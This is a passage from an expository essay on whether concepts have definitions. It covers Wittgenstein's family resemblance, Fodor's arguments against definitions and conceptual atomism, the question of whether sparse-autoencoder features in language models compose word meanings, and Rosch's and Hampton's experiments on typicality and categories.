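This definition has counterexamples too. A professional golfer who hates golf is still playing a game when she plays for the money. Suits's definition can include her if she accepts the rules in order to play golf, but Wierzbicka's excludes her because she isn't playing for pleasure. Small children do play ring-a-ring-a-roses for pleasure, but they know exactly what will happen at the end, and Wierzbicka's definition requires that players not know this. Haser (2006), in *Wierzbicka's Natural Semantic Metalanguage and cross-cultural understanding*, tests a 1996 version of the definition with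 questions drawn partly from Wittgenstein. Haser admires the method but has doubts about how it is applied.

Even a successful definition of this kind would not fully restore the classical theory. Goddard says that such paraphrases do not list necessary and sufficient conditions and can accommodate vagueness. The paraphrase of "happy", for example, describes a typical thought and the good feeling that goes with it, then adds that the happy person felt something *like* this. So Wierzbicka could be right that "game" has a definition while Wittgenstein is right that it has no sharp boundary.

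### Is a long disjunction a definition?

Wittgenstein rejects one reply to the failure to find a property that all games share. The reply is to list several properties and say that all games have in common that each has at least one of them. He answers, "Now you are only playing with words," and adds that one might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

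This is a little too dismissive, because some lists work better than others. A list of single properties is far too broad. Coliva notes that it would make war a game because it has winners and losers, and keeping a diary a game because people do it alone. But the objector can list combinations of properties instead, and describe each game in the table by the three properties it has. A rule requiring any three of the four properties would also fit every game in the table. Family resemblance therefore doesn't exclude an exact membership condition.

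Wittgenstein has a better answer when the objector proposes to define "number" by listing cardinal numbers, rational numbers, real numbers and so on. He agrees that we could use a word for a closed list like this, but denies that we use "game" that way. A complete list of the kinds of game in 1900 would have left out video games, yet people had no trouble calling them games when they appeared. So a list can be right about every game so far without being what people mean by "game".

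This answer does not apply to a trained neuron whose weights no longer change. If a neuron responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a detailed enough list of its inputs could in principle be complete, but the researcher might still not know why those inputs go together.

### Doesn't everything resemble everything?

Similarities are easy to find. Julius Kovesi, whom Midgley quotes, imagines connecting football to chess by way of tennis, since football and tennis both use a ball, and tennis and chess both have two players. But armies once bombarded cities with cannonballs, and a duel also takes two people. Kovesi says that someone who followed every similarity would end up with a mesh, not a rope. McGinn's *Against Family Resemblance* gives the example of hitting stones with sticks to clear land, which looks rather like golf but isn't a game. Suits can explain the difference,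 since a person clearing land would be willing to use a rake.

Al Zoubi examines several replies. One is that only relevant similarities count. But winning and losing is surely relevant to whether something is a game, and wars and competitions for jobs also have winners and losers. Another reply, from Bernd Prien, is that similarity is necessary but not sufficient for extending a word to something new. This avoids the counterexamples, but it doesn't explain why people extend the word to some similar things and not to others.

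A more promising reply appeals to people's purposes. Bambrough imagines islanders who classify trees by whether they are good for building boats or houses. A plantation that looks mixed to a botanist may contain only one kind of tree to them. Coliva accepts that "game" could in principle be extended to almost anything, but thinks that people extend it only as their needs require. They presumably leave out wars because wars kill people, though this isn't a strict rule, since Russian roulette is a game. Purposes help explain why "game" covers the things it does, but anyone who appeals to them concedes that resemblance alone doesn't determine what the word covers.

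McGinn has other objections. He points out that family-resemblance concepts do have something in common, namely that no common feature defines them. This would refute the claim that all concepts are family-resemblance concepts, but Wittgenstein didn't make that claim. McGinn also argues that numbers have a lot in common. For example, we can add and subtract them, and they come in different sizes. But mathematicians also add and subtract matrices, which they don't usually call numbers, and no ranking of all the complex numbers by size fits with ordinary arithmetic.

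The strongest objection to Wittgenstein is that a concept may be indefinable without being a family-resemblance concept. Perhaps all games have in common only that they are games, just as red and blue are both colours even if nobody can explain what a colour is in other terms. Wittgenstein does not rule this out. It wouldn't help the classical theory, though, because a concept that can't be analysed into conditions still has no definition.

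### How far one example goes

A single counterexample is enough to refute the view that every concept is a definition. Al Zoubi reads Wittgenstein's examples as counterexamples to the assumption that there must always be a common feature, not as a claim that there never is one. "Game" is a good counterexample to the idea that people need a definition to use a word, since they use it without one. It is a less secure counterexample to the idea that a definition always exists, because Suits came close enough to defining it that someone else might do better.

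The example of games doesn't show how common concepts without definitions are. Wittgenstein discusses "language", "game" and "number" in these passages, and suggests that words in ethics and aesthetics are similar, but he chose these words because they suited his argument. A person could accept everything he writes about games and still believe that most nouns have definitions. Showing that most concepts lack definitions would require examining a much wider range of words, or finding an argument that doesn't depend on examples.

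## How does Fodor argue that concepts have no definitions?

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who died in 2017, argued that almost no word has a definition. In 1963 he and Jerrold Katz had proposed that speakers understand a word by breaking its meaning into simpler parts, but he spent much of his later career arguing that word meanings have no such parts. He brought his arguments together in *Concepts* (1998).

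The dispute is about concepts expressed by single words. Everybody agrees that the concept of a brown cow contains the concept of brown. On the classical theory, the concept of a bachelor contains the concept "unmarried" in the same way. Fodor denies this, although he will grant that being a bachelor and being an unmarried man are the same thing. He also grants that sixty or seventy words may have definitions, but points out that the Oxford English Dictionary lists about half a million.

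Fodor holds that one expression defines another only if the two are synonyms, which requires them to apply to exactly the same things. He sets this standard because definitions are supposed to turn questions about a concept into questions about its parts. For example, learning the concept of a bachelor can't simply be learning to combine "unmarried" and "man" if "unmarried man" and "bachelor" apply to different people.

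### Defining "paint"

Fodor's best-known example is the verb "paint", which he fails to define even when he lets the definition use the noun "paint". *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) goes through his attempts, each meant to fix the one before.

| Proposed definition of "X paints Y" | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| X covers Y with paint | A paint factory explodes and covers some spectators with paint |
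| X is an agent and covers the surface of Y with paint | Someone kicks over a bucket and covers her new shoes |
| X is an agent and intentionally covers the surface of Y with paint | Michelangelo covers the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but he is painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling |
| As above, and X's primary intention is to cover Y with paint | Michelangelo dips his brush in order to cover its tip with paint |

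The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that the painter must also apply the paint in a typical way. Fodor answers that someone can paint a wall with a handkerchief, with her bare hands, or by covering herself with paint and rolling up the wall. He thinks she must instead mean to paint the wall, not merely to cover it with paint. But this condition contains the verb "paint", so it can't be used to define that verb.

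The factory and shoe counterexamples are convincing. The ceiling is less so, because English speakers naturally say that Michelangelo painted it. "Paint" may have one sense for coating things and another for depicting them, and Fodor accepts that a definition need only capture one sense of an ambiguous word such as "bank". Laurence and Margolis suspect that the brush example shows only that some true statements are odd things to say. If someone asks what you did at lunch, "I moved my jaw" is an odd answer, but it is true. Similarly, Michelangelo may paint his brush, but nobody mentions it because he does so in order to paint something else.

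If both replies work, the third definition in the table might be right for the coating sense. Deliberately dropping a ball into a bucket of paint would still be a problem for it, because this covers the ball but doesn't sound like painting it.

Fodor's case rests on more than this one verb. Philosophers have worked much harder on "knowledge", which many of them used to define as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a later example of the same kind, Henry watches McEnroe win the Wimbledon final on television and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. But the cameras have failed and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, while McEnroe is winning this year's too. Henry's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but few people would say that he knows it. Since Gettier, philosophers have added further conditions without agreeing on any.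 Even the definition of "bachelor" has critics, who ask whether it covers the Pope, or a man who has lived with his partner for years without marrying.

A defender of definitions can reply that we may have definitions we can't easily put into words. Fodor answers that nobody has proved there are no little green men on Mars either, but repeated failures to find them have convinced almost everyone. A failed search is more convincing when it was likely to succeed. English speakers can hear the difference between "rice" and "lice" without being able to describe it, so their failure to define "paint" suggests that they have no verbal definition to offer, but it is weak evidence about what they do when they use the word.

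### Looking for definitions in the laboratory

If people understand a word by retrieving its definition, words with more complicated definitions should take more effort to understand. Fodor finds this implausible even before any experiment. If "father" is defined as "male parent", the concept of a father should be harder to think with than the concept of a parent, but it doesn't seem to be.

Janet Fodor, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett tested the idea that words have definitions in *The Psychological Unreality of Semantic Representations* (1975). They reasoned that negatives such as "not" make sentences harder to understand, so if "bachelor" means "man who is not married", its hidden negative should do the same. They asked people to judge whether arguments were valid. One argument went from the premise that practically all the men in a room are not married to the conclusion that few of them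 have wives. Another used "bachelors" in place of "not married". People found arguments with words like "bachelor" easier than arguments with "not". That could have been because "bachelors" is shorter than "not married", so the researchers also tested words with negative prefixes and words such as "doubt", which behave like negatives in grammar. Words like "bachelor" had a larger advantage over "not" than these words did.

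Walter Kintsch had already looked for hidden complexity with a different method. He asked people to listen to a sentence for its meaning and to react as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. D. J. Foss had earlier found that people react more slowly when the sound follows a rare word, presumably because they are still processing the word. Kintsch kept word frequency constant and varied the supposed complexity of the words' definitions. For example, he compared "The doctor was convinced only by his visitor's pallor" with "The story was believed only by the most gullible listeners". On the usual analysis, to convince someone is to cause her to believe something, so "convince" contains "believe" and should delay the reaction more. Laurence and Margolis report that Kintsch found no difference in reaction times.

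Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980), in *Against definitions*, tested causative verbs such as "kill", which classical theorists define as "cause to die". If that definition is right, "John killed Mary" has a hidden structure in which Mary is the subject of "die", so she is less directly connected to John than in "John bit Mary". The researchers asked people how closely related pairs of words in a sentence seemed. The judgements reflected grammatical differences, such as the one between "John persuaded Mary to leave", where John persuades Mary, and "John expected Mary to leave", where what he expects is her leaving. But the judgements showed no corresponding difference between causative verbs and ordinary ones.

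By 1998 Fodor was calling it an "iron law" that in experiments definitions "always behave exactly as though they weren't there".

Laurence and Margolis suggest that these results could also arise if people store a familiar definition as a single chunk, so that using it takes no extra time. Fodor replies that children would need time to form the chunk and should first go through a stage in which its parts are separate. The psychologist Susan Carey reviewed the research in 1982 and found no good evidence of such a stage. Gergely and Bever (1986), in *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs in adults and children*, disagreed. They doubted that judgements of relatedness are a good guide to the structure of a verb's meaning, and concluded that a structure with separable parts does emerge as children reorganise their vocabulary. On their account, a stereotype of the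 event only later becomes part of what adults retrieve. If so, Fodor's results with adults would be weak evidence about how people acquire the words.

A classical theorist can also give up the idea that a definition is literally inside the concept. Perhaps someone who has the concept of a bachelor is disposed to infer that a bachelor is unmarried, but doesn't draw the inference every time she hears the word. In that case, we wouldn't expect the experiments to find anything. This reply is coherent, but it makes definitions harder to detect and so leaves less reason to believe in them.

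Two later studies did find differences. Gail McKoon and Talke Macfarland (2002) compared verbs for changes with an outside cause, such as "break", with verbs for changes that come from within, such as "bloom". Linguists usually give "break" the more complex analysis, because it includes a cause as well as a change. People took longer to recognise verbs like "break" as words and to judge sentences containing them. Silvia Gennari and David Poeppel (2003) found that people were slower with verbs for events, such as "build", than with verbs for states, such as "love", both when reading sentences and when deciding whether a string of letters was a word.

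Fodor's iron law therefore no longer fits all the evidence. But the later experiments compared large classes of verbs, so at most they show that people register something like causation or change, not that they retrieve a full definition that would separate "break" from "shatter". People may also be slower with "break" because the event is more complicated to think about, not because the word's meaning has more parts. Pitt (1999, *In defense of definitions*) calls the 1980 procedures flawed and thinks hidden structure explains the phenomena better than its absence does. Neither side has an experiment that settles whether ordinary nouns have definitions.

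### Can a sentence be true by meaning alone?

If "bachelor" means "unmarried man", then "all bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what the words mean, and nobody needs a survey to check it. Philosophers call such sentences analytic. Every definition produces at least one, so if there are no analytic sentences, there are no definitions. W. V. O. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), argued that philosophers had never explained what makes a sentence analytic without relying on notions, such as synonymy, that need the same explanation.

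Quine also argued that evidence bears on our beliefs as a group, and that we can in principle revise any of them, even one that we have treated as a definition. The Encyclopedia of the Mind's *Classical Theory of Concepts* gives an example from physics. Newtonian physicists defined momentum as mass times velocity, *mv*. They then found that the total momentum of colliding objects stays the same, and treated this as a law of nature. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, the definition and the law can't both be right. Physicists kept the law and changed the formula to

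*p* = *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two formulas give almost the same answer, but at 60 per cent of the speed of light the new one gives a momentum 25 per cent higher. What had looked like a definition turned out to be a mistake.

Hilary Putnam extended the argument to everyday words. He suggested that even "cats are animals", which looks as safe as any definition, could turn out to be false. In his example, described by Margolis and Laurence, we discover that cats are robots controlled from Mars. We would probably conclude that cats had never been animals, rather than that cats had never existed.

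Fodor takes from Quine the problem of deciding which truths about a thing belong to its definition. Not all the necessary truths can belong, because two is necessarily a prime number, but people presumably had the concept of two thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a prime. So something besides necessity must distinguish the truths that define a concept from those that don't, and Fodor sees no prospect of anyone explaining what it is. He admits that Quine didn't prove such an explanation impossible, but thinks that a science should do without definitions if it can.

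Laurence and Margolis doubt that Quine's argument reaches this far. Quine was mainly arguing against the logical positivists, who thought that analytic sentences were immune to scientific revision. Someone can give up that claim and still hold that some sentences are true because of their meaning, and that researchers can find out which. Scientific terms may also be unlike ordinary words. Laurence and Margolis imagine an honest man who says he killed his father but insists that his father is neither dead nor dying. Whatever else we learned, we would probably conclude that he wasn't using "kill" or "dead" in the ordinary way.

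Fodor accepts that we need to explain why some sentences seem analytic, or true by meaning alone, and that Quine's explanation doesn't always work. Quine thought that sentences seem analytic when many of our other beliefs depend on them. This may be true of the laws of mechanics, but hardly any of our beliefs depend on Tuesday coming before Wednesday. Fodor's explanation is that people mistake a fact about how they check for a fact about meaning. The only good way to find out whether a man is a bachelor is to find out whether he is married, but there are many ways to tell whether something is a dog. This is ingenious, but a classical theorist can reply that the obvious reason there is only one way to check is that being unmarried is part of what being a bachelor is.

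Fodor rejects definitions partly because nobody can state a principle that separates defining truths from other truths. This demand is also odd, because by his own account people use almost all their concepts without being able to state such principles, so the concept of a definition could be legitimate too. Fodor can fairly reply that a scientific theory requires more explanation than everyday speech does. Still, Quine shows that the classical theory rests on a distinction that nobody has explained, but he doesn't show that no concept has a definition.

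### What is left of "red" without "coloured"?

Removing "unmarried" from the definition of "bachelor" leaves "man", which is a concept in its own right. Fodor tries the same subtraction with "red". Anything red is coloured, so if "red" has a definition, it should be "coloured" plus some further condition. Removing "coloured" should then leave a condition that something could meet without being coloured. But the only condition that seems to turn "coloured" into "red" is being red, and once the definition includes that, "coloured" is redundant. Fodor calls this the residuum problem, because it concerns what remains after the subtraction.

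Fodor doubts that it helps to define "red" as "similar in colour to this", said while pointing at a sample, because other words raise the same problem. All dogs are animals, but he can't think of anything to add to "animal" to get "dog", other than being a dog. He has the same trouble with "chair" and "furniture". A biologist could say a good deal about what distinguishes dogs from other animals, just as a chemist can say that water is H2O. That would give a condition for being a dog, but a person doesn't have to know it to have the concept of a dog.

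Pitt agrees that "red" and "blue" have no definitions, but he doesn't think it follows that they have no parts. He relies on an old distinction between two ways a specific concept can fall under a general one. A vixen is a fox that is also female, and "female" makes sense apart from foxes. Blue, however, is a way of being coloured, and we can't describe it as coloured plus something that makes sense apart from colour. Katz had tried to represent this by giving each colour word the part "coloured" and a "distinguisher", a mark that separates it from other colour words but has no conceptual content.

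It is unclear how much a distinguisher explains. If the mark has no content and belongs only to "blue", the proposal is hard to tell apart from Fodor's view that blue is a basic concept from which people can infer "coloured". On either view, nobody can define "blue" by listing its parts. The residuum problem is Fodor's best argument against definitions because even Pitt, who defends hidden structure, accepts its conclusion for colour words.

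In 1980 Fodor and his colleagues proposed that the mind might contain a rule that whatever is blue is coloured, without "coloured" being part of "blue". By 1998 Fodor was less happy with such rules. He imagines two people who both believe that whales are mammals. One stores this as part of what "whale" means, and the other as a fact about whales. If they differ in no other way, he can't see what it means to say that they store it differently.

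### Partial definitions of verbs

Many linguists who study verbs don't accept that word meanings lack parts. Their best evidence comes from grammar. "The boy broke the window" has a counterpart, "The window broke", but "The boy hit the window" has no counterpart "The window hit". "Open", "melt" and "shatter" behave like "break", while "kick" and "touch" behave like "hit". Beth Levin and Malka Rappaport Hovav explain this by giving verbs like "break" a shared structure:

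[*x* acts] causes [*y* becomes broken]

"Open" has the same structure, but with "open" in the last position. "Hit" has a different structure because it doesn't describe a change of state. The analysis covers many verbs at once. It leaves "broken" undefined, but that doesn't matter for the purposes of the analysis. Johnson (2008) explains in *An Overview of Lexical Semantics* that much work in this field connects aspects of a verb's meaning with its grammar in this way.

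Ray Jackendoff makes a similar proposal about "keep". People can keep a bird in a cage, keep some money, keep a crowd happy and keep a trip on Saturday. He argues that "keep" always means causing a state that endures over time, and that only the kind of state varies. Fodor asks whether "cause" means the same thing in all four cases. If it doesn't, the definition fails to show what the four uses have in common. If it does, and it needs no definition to do so, then "keep" doesn't need one either. Jackendoff replied in a letter that what the uses share is too abstract to express in language. Fodor complained that Jackendoff was then not offering a definition at all. In Fodor's view, "keep" means keep, and the examples seem different because money is very different from a happy crowd.

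Pinker uses verb meanings to explain how children learn grammar. English speakers can say "Zen told the judge his story" but not "Zen repeated the judge his story", and "show Mary the etchings" but not "exhibit Mary the etchings". Pinker proposes that verbs allow this pattern only if the first person mentioned after the verb comes to possess something, at least metaphorically. Fodor asks why the judge would metaphorically possess the story when Zen tells it but not when he repeats it. Pinker answers that longer verbs tend to resist the pattern whatever they mean. Fodor takes this as a sign that the rule isn't purely about meaning.

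His more general reply is that a word can have a property that isn't part of its meaning. Speakers need to know that "boy" is a noun to use it, but nobody thinks that the concept of a boy contains the concept of a noun. Perhaps speakers mark "break" as a verb of causing in the same way. So grammatical patterns alone can't establish that meanings have parts. But saying that "keep" means keep doesn't explain why so many verbs with related meanings share a grammar, whereas the linguists do have an explanation.

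Evidence from children also favours the linguists. Stringer (2012) tested children as young as two years and ten months and argues, based on their accuracy with verbs, that they acquire verb meanings piece by piece, which would require the meanings to have pieces. Together with the reading-time results from 2002 and 2003, this makes it reasonable to believe that some verbs have a partly shared structure. It doesn't help the classical theory, because many of these linguists claim to capture only the core of a verb's meaning, which still leaves no condition that fits "break" and nothing else. Fodor regards talk of cores as a way to avoid counterexamples.

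### Concepts without parts

Fodor proposes instead that almost all word-sized concepts have no internal structure, a view known as conceptual atomism. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, explains that Fodor combines this view with the claim that a concept gets its content entirely from lawful connections between the mind and the world. On this account, your concept of a dog is about dogs because dogs reliably cause you to have it in mind, and it doesn't matter how they do so. Most people rely partly on sight to recognise dogs. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, could not, but Fodor thinks she had the same concept. If he is right, describing how someone recognises dogs is not the same as describing what their concept means.

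Fodor points out that atomism doesn't follow from the failure of definitions, because concepts could have parts of another kind. The main candidates are prototypes, which he rejects, arguing that they don't combine the way concepts do.

Atomism makes it hard to explain how anyone learns a concept. Suppose a child learns what "bachelor" means by guessing that it applies to unmarried men and then testing the guess. She can do this if she already has the concepts "unmarried" and "man". But if the concept of red has no parts, the correct guess is that "red" applies to red things, and she can't make that guess unless she already has the concept of red. So nobody can acquire a concept that has no parts by forming and testing guesses. If nearly all word-sized concepts have no parts, nearly all of them must be innate, including the concept of a carburettor.

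Fodor accepted this conclusion for many years. In a discussion recorded by Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), he introduced his argument against concept learning as one that "many people disliked". Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, observe that few people have agreed with it but that it has been hard to say exactly what is wrong with it. They think a child could acquire the concept of a dog by noticing what dogs look like and assuming that they share some hidden nature, provided that this leads her to think about dogs when she meets them. What she notices would connect her concept to dogs without defining it. Fodor made a related concession in 1998, allowing that people might be born with a tendency to form the concept of a doorknob after meeting typical doorknobs, rather than with the concept itself.

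Fodor points out that the classical theory can't explain all learning either, because it needs some basic concepts to build the others from, and people must acquire those in a different way. This is true, but a theory with a few dozen basic concepts has much less to explain than one with many thousands. Most people who reject definitions have been unwilling to accept Fodor's final conclusion, and his case against definitions doesn't require them to.

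### Are SAE features the parts of word meanings?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have given researchers a new reason to think that meanings have parts, because they rewrite a language model's representation of each word as a sum of features. Perhaps the meaning of "king" is a sum of features such as masculine, royal and leader. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) calls this the feature composition view and asks whether it survives Fodor's objections.

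Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that the view need not be true, even though adding up the features approximately reproduces the model's activity. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. She could reuse many of the columns to build other words, but they would be parts of the printed shapes, not of what the words mean. Features are more promising than strips of paper because people can often interpret them, though this has to be shown case by case.

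Grindrod replies to most of Fodor's objections. He answers Quine's doubts by saying that it is very hard to prove that no distinction exists between truths of meaning and other truths, and that research on language models might find one. The research has not found one so far, since models use the same features for grammar, facts about the world and meaning, and someone would still have to sort them. He suggests that earlier theorists' definitions failed because they asked whether a part is present or absent. A feature can contribute to a word's meaning to any degree, and researchers find features by analysing huge amounts of text, not by thinking up definitions.

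The lack of psychological evidence worries him less, because the features are a kind of evidence, although he accepts that someone will eventually have to reconcile them with psychologists' findings. This is reasonable as long as the claim is about how language models represent meaning, but it does little to show that people's concepts have parts.

Fodor asked what remains of "red" when we take "coloured" away completely. Grindrod leaves this residuum problem open and thinks that degrees of feature activation make it worse. We can also ask what would remain of "king" if the royal feature were half as strong, and it is not obvious that anything is half royal. A weaker activation might reflect a text that leaves it unclear whether the king is a monarch or a chess piece, but then the activation's strength would measure something other than a share of the meaning.

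Grindrod then examines the features of one word, using the SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained on a small language model. The word is "growing", in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from early in *Moby Dick*. He chose it because only four features contribute noticeably to it, which makes it an unusually favourable case for the feature composition view.

| Label written by a person | Activation, as a percentage of the feature's maximum |
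|---|---|
| "grow"/"grown" | 45.44 |
| Words predicting me/myself/I ? | 15.02 |
| Word endings with "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Physical/human-body-related verbs | 8.29 |

All four features fit the passage in some way. The narrator is talking about himself, and the sentence is about his mouth. A language model had labelled the last feature as responding to physical actions and states that involve force or effort, which does not describe growing grim well. Grindrod looked at the passages that activated the feature most, found phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and concluded that it responds to verbs that go with parts of the body.

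These features give information about the role of "growing" in the sentence, but together they don't define it. The first feature already means "grow", and the others add an ending and some context. Fodor had the same problem when he looked for a condition to add to "coloured" to define "red" and could only come up with "red".

This is a single word in a very small model, so Grindrod also samples features from Google's Gemma 2. Their labels mention salt, roofing materials, air conditioning systems and the credentials of pilots, which are much too specific to be the basic parts of other meanings. Larger SAEs make the problem worse, and some have up to 34 million features, far more than English has words. If an SAE has enough units, it can replace separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single feature for blue squares, because training rewards it for having fewer units active at once.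 For the same reason, a feature for women's names may stop responding to "Lily" when another feature already covers that name. Researchers have designed SAEs to learn more general features, but Grindrod finds that even these don't yield convincing basic meanings.

He concludes that word meanings don't consist of features. He prefers a holistic view, in which a model captures a word's meaning through its closeness to other words, and he would add features to the same network as items on the same level as words. He also notes that the usual way of finding features fits Fodor's atomism better than a theory of parts. An SAE produces a flat list of directions, a language model labels each one, and the list contains almost nothing about how the features are related.

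## What have experiments on human categories found?

Fodor treated prototypes as the main alternative to definitions. A prototype is a mental summary of the properties that members of a category tend to have. The prototype of a bird might include flying and singing, though plenty of birds do neither. Psychologists took up the idea in the 1970s, largely because of Eleanor Rosch's experiments.

Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a category each item was, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). In results from 1973 that Laurence and Margolis reproduce, apples scored 1.3 as fruit, plums and strawberries 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. People give these typicality ratings easily, and the ratings mostly don't depend on how common or familiar the items are.

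Typicality also predicts how people do on other tasks. They are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes about typical items. Margolis and Laurence add that when people list the members of a category, they name typical ones first, and that typicality is related to how people acquire words. Rosch (1973), in *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, argues that differences in typicality affect how people learn a category.

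The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical theory is consistent with all this but doesn't explain it. If every fruit meets the same conditions, an olive should be as good an example as an apple. Edward Smith and Douglas Medin observed that a classical theorist could explain the slower responses by supposing that people check every property of an item, and that atypical items have more properties. However, in *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that people list about as many properties for typical items as for atypical ones.

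### Measuring family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis wanted to know what makes an item typical of its category. They took from Wittgenstein the hypothesis that typical members are those that have most in common with the other members.

To test it, they had 400 students write down the attributes of everyday things, with a minute and a half for each. There were 120 items, 20 from each of six categories, and 20 students described each item. Two judges then deleted attributes that were clearly false. If an attribute listed for one item was clearly true of another, the judges credited the other item with it too.

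An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. For example, if 14 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, having wheels adds 14 to a car's score. The calculation is easier to follow with six strings of letters that Rosch and Mervis made up for another experiment, in which each letter counts as an attribute.

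| String | Weights of its letters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JXPHM | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 | 15 |
| XPHMQ | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 | 19 |
| PHMQB | 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 | 21 |
| HMQBL | 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 | 21 |
| MQBLF | 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 19 |
| QBLFS | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 15 |

M has a weight of 5 because it is in five of the strings. No letter is in all six, so no single letter could define the category, but the two middle strings share the most letters with the rest.

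Students learned to tell a set like this one from a second set that shared no letters with it. They saw the letters of each string in scrambled order, so the pattern was much less obvious than in the table. On average they made 2.8 errors on the strings with the highest scores and 5.5 on those with the lowest. After they had learned both sets, they still took 692 milliseconds to classify a low-scoring string, compared with 560 for a high-scoring one, and they ranked the high-scoring strings as better examples. When Rosch and Mervis used strings that all had the same score, these differences disappeared. This is better evidence about causes than ratings of fruit, because the strings were new to the students, while people know apples in many ways that could make them seem typical.

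In the everyday categories, the scores matched the typicality ratings closely.

| Category | Correlation between score and typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

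Resembling a neighbouring category has the opposite effect. Students rated pictures of chairs as worse examples when the chairs shared more attributes with sofas, stools and cushions, with a correlation of −0.67. For cars and the attributes they shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was −0.86.

The last two columns of the table may explain why definitions seem plausible. People who heard about the experiment generally told Rosch and Mervis that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they couldn't think of one without counterexamples. Someone who thinks of cars, trucks and buses when she hears "vehicle" will find many attributes they share, but most of these won't be true of skates or lifts. Someone who labels a feature from the passages that activate it most could make the same mistake, as Paulo and colleagues' labeller did when it wrote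 a label about buffers.

In four of the six categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 items, and in the other two, no attribute was. Three of these four attributes were also true of many things outside the category. For instance, people eat all the fruits, but they also eat bread.

This evidence against definitions isn't conclusive, because an attribute could count only if some student wrote it down within a minute and a half. Few students would have written that a fruit develops from the ovary of a flower, which is roughly how botanists define it. Members of narrower categories also had more in common. Rosch and Mervis found many attributes shared by all the chairs in their pictures, and many shared by all the cars, although sofas may have most of the attributes found for chairs. The case for family resemblance over definitions is therefore strongest for broad categories such as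 furniture.

Rosch and Mervis present their results as confirming Wittgenstein's argument that a category doesn't need defining criteria. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wittgenstein did not claim that family resemblance defines a category. Psychologists who wanted family resemblance to replace definitions had to say how much resemblance is enough for something to belong to a category.

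### Hampton's threshold model

James Hampton proposed an answer in 1979. He collected the properties that people associate with everyday categories and found that the more of these properties an item had, the more likely people were to count it as a member. On his threshold model, an item belongs to a category if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ≥ *t*

Here each *x* is 1 if the item has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't, each *w* is the importance of that property, and *t* is the cut-off.

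Suppose an object gets 3 points for carrying people, 2 for having wheels, 2 for having an engine and 1 for steering, and counts as a vehicle if it scores at least 5. A car scores 8, a train, which has no steering, scores 7, and a bicycle and a motorboat each score 6. All of them are vehicles, although none of the four properties is necessary. A rowing boat scores only 4, so it is not a vehicle. Lowering the cut-off to 4 would include it, but also a lawnmower that has wheels and an engine. A realistic model would need more properties and better weights, but would work the same way.

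The model is attractive partly because the same score explains both membership and typicality, with a car well above the cut-off and a bicycle only just above it. It can also explain borderline cases, because if the weights and the cut-off vary a little, so will people's answers about items near the cut-off. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) did find that people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about whether bookends are furniture.

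If the weights and cut-off are fixed, however, the model specifies exactly which items belong to a category. A classical definition is the special case where the cut-off is so high that an item needs every property. The simplest neurons in a network follow a rule of the same form, although their inputs may not be properties that anyone would recognise.

### Are some even numbers more even than others?

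Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found that people rate some even numbers as better examples than others, although all even numbers meet the definition equally well. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), 4 scored 1.1 and 106 scored 3.9. Among odd numbers, 3 scored 1.6 and 447 scored 3.7. People also rated some examples of "female" and "plane geometry figure" as better than others.

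Armstrong and colleagues then repeated one of Rosch's timing experiments. People were faster to confirm that an item belonged to one of these well-defined categories if it was a typical example, just as they were with fruit and vehicles.

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether people really think some numbers are more even than others. They asked a new group directly whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. These people judged that categories such as "odd number" are well defined, but then gave graded ratings to the members of those categories.

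"Even number" has a definition, yet people who know it still rate some even numbers as better examples than others and respond faster to the good ones. The same findings for "fruit" therefore can't show whether "fruit" has a definition. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a concept's structure from typicality. Rosch and Mervis could accept the result, because they had already written that family resemblance applies to categories whether or not they have formal criteria. But the argument against definitions then has to rest on other evidence, mainly that people who look for the common attributes of furniture or games rarely find them.

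Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept's core determines what belongs to the category, while people use other properties to recognise members quickly. For example, a grandmother is the mother of a parent, but people recognise grandmothers by their grey hair and glasses. Margolis and Laurence give two examples that a theory based on the prototype alone would get wrong. Tina Turner was a grandmother but did not look like one, and Mrs Doubtfire, who looked like a grandmother, was a man in disguise in the film of that name.

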